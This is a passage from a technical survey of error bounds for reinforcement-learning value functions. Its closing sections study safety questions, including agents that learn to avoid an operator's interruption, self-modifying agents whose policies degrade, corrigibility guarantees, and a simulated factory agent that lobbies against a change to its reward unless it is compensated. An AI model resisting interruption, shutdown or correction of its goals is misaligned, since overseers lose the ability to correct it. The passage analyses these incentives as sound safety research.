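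Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, prove that when evaluating a fixed policy, a largest residual of B implies a uniform error between B/(1+γ) and B/(1−γ). They also show that in every MDP, some estimate attains the upper bound. For example, if an estimate is too high by c everywhere, its target is too high by γc, so the residual is only (1−γ)c. At γ = 0.99, a largest residual of 1 therefore puts the uniform error between about 0.5 and 100.

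The residual also bounds the performance loss directly. The greedy policy takes exactly the actions that T assumes, so Q̂ has the same residual when the agent evaluates that policy. Q̂ is therefore within B/(1−γ) of both the optimal values and the values of the greedy policy, and

loss ≤ 2B/(1−γ).

With B = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 10. Bounding ε first and then applying Singh and Yee's theorem gives a bound of 1,000. For the skipper, the actual loss is 2.5, the direct bound is 4.4, and the bound from the general theory of repeated errors is 44.

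### Why the certificate is hard to use

The maximum covers all state-action pairs, including those the agent has never tried. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2 with no reward, both true values are zero, the discount factor is 0.99, and the data contain only the transition from state 1. If the estimates are 99 for state 1 and 100 for state 2, the residual in the data is 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0, but both estimates are badly wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues show that whenever the data lack a pair the policy can reach, some value function has zero residual throughout the data but a positive value error.

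Random checks can't establish a bound that holds for every pair. If 10,000 randomly chosen pairs all have residuals below some limit, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.03 per cent of all pairs exceed it. In a problem with 10²⁰ pairs, that could still be 3 × 10¹⁶ of them. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (2026) derives a certificate from samples of this kind, but states that the certificate doesn't imply a small Bellman error in every state. The largest term in the certificate is generally the one for how often the policy leaves the region that the algorithm controls.

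Random transitions cause a different problem. The Bellman residual compares an estimate with the average target, but the agent observes only one target at a time. The average squared temporal-difference error is therefore

(Bellman residual)² + variance of the target.

Suppose the skipper has learned Q* exactly and sails from the poor ground. The target is 9 if the boat gets through and 6.75 if the weather turns it back. The target averages 7.5, which equals the skipper's estimate, so the residual is zero, but the mean squared temporal-difference error is 1.125. If the skipper trained by adjusting both the estimate and the target to reduce this error, the estimates could move away from Q* to make the target vary less.

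Two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state would remove the variance term, because the product of their temporal-difference errors averages to the squared residual. A simulator can provide both outcomes, but an agent in the real world can rarely return to exactly the same state. Researchers call this the double sampling problem.

Residuals can reveal some problems even without a certificate. Steier recommends fitting value functions to data from a random policy and checking whether residuals on separate test data grow with the horizon. If they do, the function class is probably unsuitable.

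### Small Bellman error, large value error

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether a small average residual, which they call the Bellman error, at least indicates an accurate network. They evaluated expert policies for five simulated robots and estimated the true values by running the policies. The simulations had no randomness, so there was no variance term.

They compared Baird's residual minimization, which also changes the estimates inside the target, with fitted Q-evaluation, the version of fitted Q-iteration for a fixed policy. To vary the data, they added noise to the expert's actions and replaced some with random ones. The table shows the results for the humanoid robot, with the average value error as a fraction of the average true value.

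| Method | Share of random actions | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual minimization | none | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Residual minimization | 10% | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Residual minimization | 50% | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | none | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 10% | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 50% | 483.69 | 0.10 |

When 50 per cent of actions were random, residual minimization's Bellman error was almost 7,000 times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation's, but its value error was six times larger. Fitted Q-evaluation was more accurate on every robot whenever the data included noise.

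A value network can have small Bellman residuals and large value errors for two reasons. One is missing data, as in the two-state example. The other is that errors at successive states can cancel in the residual. If all estimates are too high by 1, the residual at γ = 0.99 is 0.01. If each is wrong by 1 in a random direction, the residual is typically around 1, about a hundred times larger, although the value errors are the same size. Residual minimization therefore favours errors that are similar at neighbouring states.

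None of this contradicts the certificate, which uses the largest residual over all pairs rather than an average over data. A smaller average residual went with a smaller value error when the researchers compared networks trained by the same method on the policy's own data. The average residual failed as an indicator of value error when they compared different methods or trained on data from another policy.

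### Minimizing the largest residual

In *Global Optimization for Value Function Approximation* (2010), Marek Petrik and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed a method that directly minimizes the largest residual. Finding the best value function for a fixed policy is a linear program, and so is finding the best policy for a fixed value function. Choosing both together is a bilinear program, and its exact solution makes the largest residual as small as the function class allows. If the class contains V*, the solution is V*.

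The program considers only value functions that are at least as large as their Bellman update in every state, so no residual is negative. Subtracting a constant from all the values afterwards halves the largest residual without changing any decision. Bilinear programs are generally hard to solve exactly, and this one has constraints for every state and action.

### Networks with verified bounds

A computer can verify a uniform bound on a small network's error, given a formula for how the environment behaves. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, did this for an object moving along a line with controllable acceleration. Their network has one hidden layer of 16 neurons and learns a value function whose sign indicates which combinations of position and velocity the object can reach within one unit of time.

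After training, a solver searches the whole region for a point where the residual exceeds a chosen limit. If it finds one, the researchers train the network further near that point and run the solver again. If it proves that no such point exists, the limit holds throughout the region. Since the task has a fixed duration and no discounting, the uniform error is at most the error at the boundary time plus the residual limit times the duration.

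The smallest error bound that Solanki and colleagues could verify was 0.243, and the final check took about an hour and a half. For scale, the function that defines the starting region has a value of −0.5 at its centre. Further training could not get the error below the next target, 0.219. They note that the solver limits the size of the network in practice.

Without a fixed duration or a discount factor, even a tiny uniform residual may give no bound on the value error. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) gives a simple example in which the residual is below an arbitrarily small limit everywhere, but shrinks so slowly as the system approaches its resting point that the accumulated total is infinite. Liu therefore compares the residual with the cost the system incurs at each moment. If the residual is never more than 5 per cent of that cost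 throughout a suitable region, the estimated value is within 5 per cent of the optimal one, and the resulting controller's total cost is at most about 10.5 per cent above the optimum.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations*, tested neural value functions in up to 1,024 dimensions on a problem constructed to have a known solution. They could measure the network's error against that solution, but this does not verify a bound at every point. They also report a certificate verified with interval arithmetic for a separate structured test. In another example, the usual residual for continuous-time problems fails to detect a wrong solution with a kink, while a residual that compares values at points a small distance apart detects it.

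A brief arXiv search for papers on certified value errors from 2025 and 2026 found no verified uniform bound for a deep network on a task as large as an Atari game. The search did not cover earlier papers or other publications, so one may exist elsewhere.

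## Which weaker assumptions still give a guarantee?

A learner can choose a good policy without accurate values everywhere, because overestimates and underestimates affect its choice differently. Underestimating a bad policy's value does no harm, even when the error is large.

Suppose the learner compares whole policies. Let J(π) be the true expected return of policy π from the start, and Ĵ(π) the learner's estimate of it. Suppose that no policy's return is overestimated, and that the estimate for some comparison policy π_c is at most b too low. The learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest estimate. Then

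J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π_c) ≥ J(π_c) − b.

The first inequality holds because Ĵ(π̂) is not an overestimate, the second because π̂ has the highest estimate, and the third by the definition of b. The chosen policy is therefore at most b worse than the comparison policy, no matter how much the learner underestimates all the others.

If estimates can be up to u too high, the first inequality weakens by u and the bound becomes b + u. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves this general version and shows that it is tight. A small b requires a good estimate for only one good policy, whereas a small u requires that no policy has a large overestimate. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare expect u to be large in most real problems because there are far more policies than data points and most policies are bad, so the learner will probably overestimate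 some bad policy and choose it.

In the earlier example of the idling machine, suppose the learner values idling at 0 because it has little data on it. The uniform error is then 49.5 and Singh and Yee's theorem allows a loss of 9,900, but the machine works forever, so its actual loss is zero.

The penalty on an estimate has to be larger where the data are scarcer, because lowering every estimate by the same amount changes no choice. Subtracting 1,000 from all of them, for example, removes the overestimates but raises b by 1,000.

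### Lower estimates from a fixed dataset

Steier explains that pessimistic methods lower the value estimates for uncertain actions because an offline learner can't try those actions to check the estimates.

In the earlier example, the data contain 10,000 tries of one action, with an average reward of 0.7, and one try each of 100 others. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, all 101 averages are within √(ln(202/0.05)/(2n)) of their true means with 95 per cent confidence, where n is the number of tries. This margin is 0.02 for the first action and 2.04 for the others. The learner subtracts the margin from each average, which gives 0.68 for the first action and at most −1.04 for the others, so it picks the first.

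Pessimistic value iteration, introduced by Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang, extends this to longer tasks. In each round, the learner estimates the Bellman update from the data and subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a) at least as large as the estimate's possible error. Once the values have settled, every state-action pair satisfies

TQ̂ − 2Γ ≤ Q̂ ≤ TQ̂.

By the right-hand inequality, each estimate is at most the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the greedy policy's next action. Applying this repeatedly replaces the estimates with actual rewards, so the greedy policy earns at least its estimated value. By the left-hand inequality, each step of the comparison policy adds at most 2Γ to its underestimation, so

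b ≤ E[ Σ γᵗ · 2Γ(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the average is over the states and actions that the comparison policy visits. If Γ is 0.01 at each of them and γ = 0.99, b is at most 2. The penalty can be enormous everywhere else, so the data need to cover only the comparison policy, not every policy as under concentrability.

With function approximation, a valid Γ is hard to compute. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, use a simpler rule. They estimate how common each state-action pair is in the data and assign zero value to any pair whose estimate falls below a threshold, both in the training targets and when choosing actions. This amounts to adding a terminal state with no further reward and treating rare pairs as if they led to it.

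The guarantee bounds how much worse the resulting policy can be than any policy that rarely leaves the well-covered region. If the comparison policy spends 1 per cent of its discounted time outside that region, the bound increases by at most 1 when γ = 0.9 and values go up to 10. The sampling error shrinks like 1/√n but grows with the cube of the effective horizon.

The filter considers the state and the action together. Some earlier methods checked only how often the data contain an action in a given state, so if a state appears once, its one recorded action seems to have a probability of 100 per cent. In two small test problems, this made some of those methods less reliable as the dataset grew, because rare transitions began to appear. They became reliable again only with much more data.

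Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid estimating how common each pair is. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. For each candidate policy, keep every function in the class whose Bellman residual for that policy is small on the data.
2. Value the policy at the lowest start-state value that any of these functions gives it.
3. Choose the policy with the highest such value.

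The first step takes the temporal-difference error and subtracts the smallest error that any function in the class achieves on the same targets, to remove the variance of the target. This works if the class contains the Bellman update, so the method still requires approximate completeness for every candidate policy.

If each policy's true value function remains after the first step, the lowest remaining start-state value never overestimates that policy's true value. For the comparison policy, b is at most the difference between the highest and lowest remaining start-state values. This difference is a discounted sum of Bellman residuals over the states the comparison policy visits, and it is small if the data cover those states.

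When the assumptions hold exactly, the loss relative to the comparison policy is of order

V/(1−γ) · √( C_c · ln(|F||Π|/δ) / n ),

where V is the largest possible value, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of functions and policies, and C_c measures how well the data cover the comparison policy alone. With a million of each, C_c = 10, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, a loss of at most a tenth of V takes about 3 million records, ignoring constants. If one of the candidate policies collected the data, C_c is 1 for that policy, so the learned policy cannot be much worse than it.

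Searching all policies this way is usually infeasible. Xie and colleagues also give a practical version, but in general its error shrinks only like n^(−1/5), where n is the number of samples, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data instead of the four times needed at an n^(−1/2) rate.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the best possible sample size under single-policy coverage as settled for learners that model the transition probabilities instead of the values.

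### The price of pessimism

Pessimism gives no guarantee relative to better policies that the data don't cover. If one of the 100 actions tried once has a true average reward of 1, the learner still picks the action worth 0.7. A hospital's records can't show that a treatment its doctors never used would have worked better.

The guarantee also depends on a valid penalty. Assigning zero value to state-action pairs that are rare in the data is safe only if returns can't be negative, and the filter needs an accurate estimate of the data distribution. If a penalty is too small, some policies remain overestimated and the bound includes u again.

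A cruder approach penalizes policies for differing from the one that collected the data, no matter how plentiful the data are. Buckman and colleagues show that this is a special case of penalizing uncertainty, one that uses a very loose measure of uncertainty. Such a method may not find the optimal policy even with unlimited data, and with a strong enough penalty it only imitates the data.

Single-policy coverage is also not sufficient for every function class. The method of Xie and colleagues models the values of each candidate policy, whereas the earlier counterexample with four value functions concerns classes that model only Q*. Liu and colleagues, who present that counterexample in a 2026 paper, also show that penalizing departures from a reference policy can restore a guarantee, as a large enough action gap does. Their analysis also gives the first guarantee with function approximation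 for Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used pessimistic method.

### Errors averaged over visited states

A function class may fit well almost everywhere and badly in a few places that hardly matter. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) therefore replaces the maximum representation error with an average over the states and actions that a policy visits. This average must be small for every policy, and the class must fit the Bellman update of every possible next-step value function, so the assumption still resembles completeness.

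One weaker assumption requires the average of the fourth power of the error to be at most ζ_avg⁴, with similar conditions on lower powers. If no policy spends more than one step in 10,000 at some state-action pair, the error there can be as large as 10ζ_avg. Any error is allowed at a pair that no policy can reach.

Their agent learns online, by acting on optimistic estimates. Over K episodes of H steps, its average loss per episode is of order

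√(dH³) · ζ_avg + d√(H³/K),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the eluder dimension, roughly the number of observations needed before the rest become predictable. With d = 100, H = 10 and ζ_avg = 0.001, the first term is about 0.3, out of a maximum total reward of 10. More episodes reduce only the second term.

The agent doesn't need to know ζ_avg. It can start with a large guess and halve it repeatedly, running longer each time, until the estimated return changes by more than the theory allows. It then goes back to the last policy that passed this test.

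### Evaluating a policy chosen in advance

Estimating the value of a given policy is easier than finding a good policy, because the data only have to match that one policy. Fitted Q-evaluation can still diverge, because each fit weights errors by how often each state-action pair appears in the data, while the Bellman update shrinks errors weighted by how often the policy visits each pair.

van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, correct the mismatch by reweighting the records. Imagine trajectories that start in a random state from the data, follow the policy, and stop with probability 1−γ at each step. Each record's weight is the frequency of its state-action pair in these trajectories divided by its frequency in the data.

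Following the policy for one more step can raise the frequency of any state-action pair by a factor of at most 1/γ. The Bellman update multiplies squared errors by γ², and the change in frequencies multiplies them by at most 1/γ, so the weighted root-mean-square error is multiplied by at most √γ. If the function class is convex, fitting cannot increase this error.

In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example with γ = 0.9, the data contain both states equally often and θ grows by 8 per cent each round. Imagined trajectories visit state 1 only if they start there, so state 1's share falls from 50 to 5 per cent. Each round then multiplies θ by 0.91, so the estimates converge to the correct values of zero.

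With exact weights and unlimited data, the average error is at most 1/(1−√γ) times the error of the best fit in the class, a factor of about 200 at γ = 0.99. For a linear class, the earlier Pythagorean argument reduces this factor to 10.

The method does not require Bellman completeness, but the data must cover everything the policy does, and the learner must estimate the weights using a class that can represent them. Because of this extra requirement, the result is consistent with the proof by Foster and colleagues that realizability and ordinary coverage are not enough for a guarantee. Errors in the weights matter only where the value class fails to represent the Bellman updates. The convexity assumption excludes ordinary neural networks of fixed size.

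The improvement in practice was modest. On 50 datasets from a version of the CartPole balancing task, learned weights reduced the average error in the policy's value from 6.0 to 5.1, and the weighted method was more accurate on 44 of them.

Bellman calibration, which the same two researchers also introduced in 2025, corrects a value estimate after training. Morimura explains that it groups states with similar estimated values, replaces each group's estimates with the group's average Bellman target, and repeats this several times. The method requires neither completeness nor a class that contains the true values, because averaging within groups preserves the contraction.

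But states with the same estimate can have different errors. If two equally common states both have an estimate of 10 and true values of 8 and 12, calibration puts them in the same group and can't separate them. Morimura's error-guided version, which groups states by predicted error, can lower one estimate and raise the other. Its bound on the average error is the sum of two parts:

- the error of the calibration step, which shrinks with more offline data and more rounds, apart from errors in correcting for the difference between the two policies
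- a coverage factor times the effective horizon times the typical variation of the original error within a group

If the coverage factor is 1, γ = 0.9 and the variation within groups is 0.1, the second part is 1.

The offline data must include every action the policy might take. The method learns to predict errors from its small sample of the policy's own experience, using either full returns or single steps. The experiments use single steps, which add a term to the bound for the inherent Bellman error of the grouping. More data does not necessarily reduce this term. On the three control tasks, ordinary calibration made the original estimates worse. For the HalfCheetah robot, the typical error was 25.7 originally, 29.5 after ordinary calibration and 23.0 after error-guided calibration.

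Occupancy weighting and calibration can help to choose among a few candidate policies, but they don't find a policy. If every candidate's return is known to within e, the return of the one with the highest estimate is at most 2e below the best candidate's. Searching over many policies is harder because each new policy visits different states, so it needs its own weights and coverage.

### Staying close to a reference policy

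Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, change the objective instead. Their agent maximizes reward minus τ times the KL divergence of its policy from a given reference policy. The KL divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. Developers use similar penalties when fine-tuning language models with human feedback.

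The best policy for a single decision multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(reward/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A small reward error therefore changes the probabilities only slightly, whereas it can make a greedy policy switch actions completely. Near the optimum, the loss grows with the square of the change. If every estimated reward is within ζ of the truth, the loss in the penalized objective is at most

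ζ²/(2τ).

With ζ = 0.1 and τ = 1, this is 0.005, whereas a greedy choice can lose 2ζ = 0.2 in ordinary reward.

Hong and colleagues extend this to an agent that learns as it acts. Representation error adds a loss of order ζ²/τ per round for single decisions and H³ζ²/τ per episode for tasks with H steps. The function class need not contain the true values, but ζ is still the maximum error over all states and actions. For multi-step tasks, ζ measures the error in fitting the Bellman updates that arise during learning. The basic algorithm needs ζ as an input, although trying several values can remove this requirement.

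The squared error is an advantage only for the penalized objective. Suppose the reference policy takes the best action with probability p. The penalty can then reduce the reward by up to τ·ln(1/p), so the total loss in reward is at most τ·ln(1/p) + ζ²/(2τ). The best choice of τ makes this bound ζ√(2 ln(1/p)), which is again proportional to ζ. For p = 1/1,000 it is about 3.7ζ, a weaker guarantee than the 2ζ for acting greedily.

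## What does a small value error say about behaviour and safety?

The guarantees so far limit how much reward an agent can lose. People who deploy an agent often care about specific behaviour, such as whether it finishes its task or lets someone switch it off. They can use a bound on lost reward to settle such questions only if the behaviour makes a large enough difference to the reward.

### Small losses and complete failures

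The corridor example illustrates Singh and Yee's warning that an agent can fail completely and still have a small loss when discounting makes a distant goal worth little. At γ = 0.99, errors of 0.000033 can leave the agent waiting forever 500 steps from a goal worth 1. Its loss is 0.0066, which equals the theorem's bound of 2 × 0.000033/0.01, so the guarantee holds even though the agent never reaches the goal.

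Singh and Yee therefore advise care in choosing payoffs and discount factors. Making the goal worth 1,000 widens the gap between going forward and waiting a thousandfold, but this doesn't help if the errors grow in the same proportion. Raising γ helps until about 0.998, where the gap, roughly (1−γ)γ⁵⁰⁰, is largest. The agent then tolerates errors of up to 0.00037, about eleven times as much as before. Above that γ, the gap shrinks because a short delay hardly matters. Rewarding the agent with 0.002 for every step forward, instead of 1 at the end, helps more. With γ = 0.99, waiting then lowers the return by about 0.002, so the agent tolerates errors of up to 0.001.

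Two policies can also have nearly the same return and treat people very differently. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) describes four patients who receive either surgery or medication at each of two time steps. Giving everyone surgery both times has the best total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Surgery followed by medication has a total of 29 and lowers the share of harmed patients to a quarter. A guarantee of coming within 1 of the best total allows either policy.

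### Rare harms

Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000. This risk lowers its Q value by 0.001, so an estimate that ignores the harm is wrong by only 0.001.

If the action also earns 0.0005 more than a safe alternative, the safe action is still better by 0.0005 overall, and errors slightly above 0.00025 can reverse the ranking. An agent that takes the risky action at every step loses only 0.05 in discounted reward at γ = 0.99, but over a million steps it has a 63 per cent chance of causing the harm at least once. The risk probably won't show up in the data, since 10,000 tries have a 99 per cent chance of producing no harm.

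If the risky action earns 0.002 more, it has the higher value under Q*, and reducing ε makes the agent more likely to take it. Preventing this requires a different reward or objective, such as planning for the worst case.

### From lost reward to the probability of failure

A bound on the loss can still limit how often an agent fails if failures are costly enough. Suppose a policy fails with probability p, and that changing it to avoid the failures would raise its expected return by at least Δ per failure avoided. The changed policy then earns at least pΔ more. If the original policy's loss is at most L, no policy can earn more than L above it. So pΔ ≤ L, and

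p ≤ L/Δ.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, Singh and Yee's theorem gives L = 2. If a failure lowers the return by 10, the probability of failure is at most 20 per cent. If it lowers the return by only 1, the bound is 200 per cent, so it doesn't limit the probability of failure. The last column of the table uses the leading term for Q-learning with 1,000 table entries.

| Cost of a failure, Δ | Bound on p when ε = 0.01 | ε needed for p ≤ 1% | Samples for that ε |
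|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 0.005 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 20% | 0.0005 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1 | none | 0.00005 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no failure can reduce the return by more than 1/(1−γ), so this method never gives a bound below 2ε. A designer can add a larger penalty for failure, but that also widens the range of values the agent has to learn.

The argument applies only when avoiding failures raises the expected return. It doesn't apply to the risky action, because avoiding that harm lowers the expected return by 0.002.

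The 20 per cent bound is weaker for later failures, because Δ measures the loss in return from the start. A failure that causes a loss of 10 at step t lowers the initial return by only 10γᵗ, so the bound becomes 20 per cent divided by 0.99ᵗ, which exceeds 100 per cent after about 160 steps.

The uniform error gives a much stronger guarantee for a single bad decision. A greedy agent with ε = 0.01 never takes an action more than 0.02 worse than the best one, so it never makes a choice with an expected loss of 10. Small risks can still add up. Suppose each action has a 0.2 per cent chance of an accident that reduces the return by 10, and an otherwise equal alternative has no risk. The action gap is 0.02, which errors of 0.01 can just cancel. An agent that always takes the risk loses 0.02/0.01 = 2, the most the theorem allows. Its expected discounted number of accidents is 0.2, in line with the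 20 per cent bound, but its chance of at least one accident in 1,000 steps is 86 per cent.

### Learning not to avoid the stop button

An operator may need to interrupt an agent that is about to do something harmful. If interruptions cost the agent reward, it may learn to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. Whenever it rains, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This gives the robot an incentive to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to go out.

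Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Q-learning has this property because its target uses the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one. Interruptions affect which experiences the agent collects, but not the values it converges to. SARSA's target uses the action the agent takes, so its learned values include the reward lost to interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong also give a modified SARSA that is safely interruptible.

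They derive the accuracy of the estimates from the convergence of tabular Q-learning instead of assuming it. Convergence requires enough exploration that the agent must ignore some interruptions. Under one of their schedules, it can still ignore about 7 per cent of them after a million steps. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which studies several agents learning together, also notes that the result for Q-learning depends on exploration.

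Convergence describes the limit, and at any finite time some error remains. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's own examples, a small error is enough to change the agent's behaviour. With γ = 0.5, action a earns 1 and leads to a state where the operator may interrupt the agent. Action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent where it is. The true values are 2 for a and 1.9 for b, so underestimating a and overestimating b by 0.05 each produces a tie. An agent that always takes b earns 1.8 instead of 2, which is exactly the loss that Singh and Yee's theorem allows, and the operator can never interrupt it.

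Q-learning still gives the agent no systematic incentive to avoid interruptions, because nothing in its target favours b. But an error bound of ε rules out avoiding interruptions only if ε is less than half the action gap.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also proves convergence, for an idealised agent in a much broader class of environments. The agent's estimates approach the true action values of its own policy. The value of that policy then approaches the value of the best next action, apart from a small difference due to exploration.

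### Agents that change their own policy

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent that can replace its own policy at any step. They assume that its loss, measured from the start, is at most L. At step t, its loss from then on can be as large as

min( L/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1−γ) ).

The reason is again discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so the agent can eventually follow a terrible policy without its loss at the start exceeding L. With L = 2 and γ = 0.99, the worst case reaches the maximum loss of 100 after about 390 steps. Reducing L to 0.01 delays this only to about 920 steps.

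An agent that always acts greedily on estimates with uniform error ε doesn't deteriorate this way, because Singh and Yee's bound applies in every state. Once the agent has replaced its policy, that bound no longer applies to its behaviour, but the guarantee on the discounted return from the start still holds. Tětek and colleagues point out that this guarantee is enough if people care only about discounted reward, but they think it more likely that designers discount for practical reasons, such as making the computation easier.

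A small average loss can also hide a total loss in rare cases. In an example based on theirs, the agent first observes either a common signal or a rare one, which has probability 2 per cent. If it then chooses the right action, it earns 1 at every later step. Its policy chooses correctly only after the common signal. After the rare signal it loses the full value of 99, so its average loss is 1.98, within the allowed 2.

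Tětek and colleagues present these as worst cases, not predictions. They also leave out any mechanism that would let people correct the agent.

### Corrigibility

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. In its announcement *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, describes Orseau and Armstrong's work as a new approach to making agents corrigible.

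Nayebi (2025) uses the L/Δ argument in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* to bound the probability of unsafe behaviour. In the simplest version, an assistant can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for a human's approval. Its utility is a weighted sum of five scores, for deferring to the human, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that a high task score can never make up for unsafe behaviour. Replacing an unapproved action with waiting therefore raises the utility by at least a margin Δ₁. Similar margins Δ₂ and Δ₃ apply to lying and to irreversible effects.

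Suppose the weights are 16, 9, 8, 4 and 1, the task score lies between −1 and 1, and the score for irreversible effects is either 0 or −1. The margins are then 10, 10 and 2. An assistant that exactly maximizes a learned utility within 0.01 of the true one loses at most 0.02. Its probability of failure is at most

0.02 × (1/10 + 1/10 + 1/2) = 1.4 per cent.

Nayebi's formula gives 4.2 per cent because it adds four times the model error to the loss, although the loss already reflects that error.

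Nayebi assumes that the learned utility is uniformly accurate. The abstract describes the error as mean-squared, but the theorems require a bound on the largest error over all possible histories. Nayebi concludes that the remaining challenge is the standard machine-learning problem of estimating the five scores accurately. But standard training minimizes an average error, which doesn't guarantee the required bound.

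The guarantee for longer interactions is much weaker. The proof replaces an unsafe action in one round, which may change everything that happens later, so each margin must exceed 2Bγ/(1−γ), where B is the largest utility possible in one round. Nayebi finds that suitable weights exist only for γ below 1/3 at best. The order of the weights further requires γ to be below 1/9, because Δ₃ is at most the fourth weight and B is more than four times that weight.

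For larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. But if clipping keeps each round's utility between −M and M, no margin can exceed 2M, while the later rounds can still differ by as much as 2Mγ/(1−γ). So even with clipping, the margin can be guaranteed to outweigh that difference only if γ is below 1/2.

The bound on the failure probability also grows like 1/γᵗ. At γ = 0.05, summing over five rounds multiplies the bound by about 170,000. The paper also gives a condition under which the assistant benefits people overall. Over several rounds, this condition holds only if the assistant's worst expected task score equals the highest possible score and the error is zero. Nayebi's single-round bound still holds if the uniform error is small, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for long interactions.

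*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) considers an agent whose reward function people can replace while it runs. To keep the agent from resisting, the design compensates it for each change with the optimal value under the old reward minus the optimal value under the new one. In one simulation, the agent runs a car factory and earns twice as much for petrol cars as for electric ones, until people decide to penalize petrol cars. The agent gives up some production to lobby against the change if it isn't compensated, but never lobbies if it is.

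Holtman proves this property for an agent that knows the optimal values exactly. If each of the two values is wrong by up to ε, the compensation can be wrong by up to 2ε, which can restore an incentive to manipulate the change. The agent still won't lobby if this incentive is smaller than the value it loses by lobbying, which in the factory is one petrol car per step.

### Bounds that rest on other uniform assumptions

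Some researchers derive the bound on the Q error from another uniform assumption. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) consider an agent that makes public decisions using a model of how society will respond. They call its policy approximately aligned if the expected discounted social welfare is within a chosen tolerance of the optimum.

To guarantee a small welfare loss, the model's predictions must be accurate for every state and action. If welfare lies between 0 and 1 at each step and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 100 requires a KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities below 1.25 × 10⁻¹³. The predicted probability of any event can then be wrong by at most 2.5 in ten million.

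Berdoz and Wattenhofer think it unlikely that anyone could use such a policy as a primary tool for social decisions. They propose a filter for the decisions of any other policy, which allows an action only if its estimated value is above a threshold that rises with the model's error. With high probability, every allowed action leads to states from which some policy could still achieve a chosen level of welfare, on average.

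This guarantee holds under much larger errors. A KL divergence of 5 × 10⁻⁷ raises the threshold by 10, while guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 would require a divergence below 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹. The guarantee still holds when the model is poor, but the filter may then block every action. It also ensures only that a good policy remains possible, so the agent may still follow a bad one.

In the medical setting, Li, Wu and Shi subtract a harm penalty from each patient's outcome and then run fitted Q-iteration. They bound the Q error and the loss in the combined objective, assuming that the harm estimates are uniformly accurate, that the function class is linear and Bellman complete, and that the data cover every direction in feature space.

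A small loss in that objective doesn't limit harm, because better outcomes can offset additional harm. The bound on harm therefore also requires that small action gaps are rare. Suppose the probability of a gap smaller than x is at most x. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.01 then allows excess harm of up to 4, on a scale where certain harm at every step counts as 100.

On a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, one version of the method reduced the estimated harm rate from 0.268 to 0.081, while the average outcome fell from 6.06 to 5.11. The harm estimates depend on an assumed correlation between a patient's outcomes under different treatments. This correlation can't be estimated from the data because they include each patient's outcome only under the treatment given.

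*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) assumes that its estimates are uniformly accurate and that its function class can represent the Q-function exactly. Under these and other assumptions, the correct value in a simplified model of the problem probably lies between an ensemble's lowest and highest estimates. The paper acknowledges that, for simplicity, its analysis ignores the correlation over time between real measurements from the same patient.

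### One environment and one reward

Q* is defined for a particular environment, which may change in deployment. Suppose the skipper learns Q* exactly while sailing succeeds one day in three, but then the weather worsens and it succeeds only one day in ten. Staying at the poor ground is now the best choice, worth 5, compared with 4.74 for sailing if the skipper keeps trying. But sailing still has the higher learned value.

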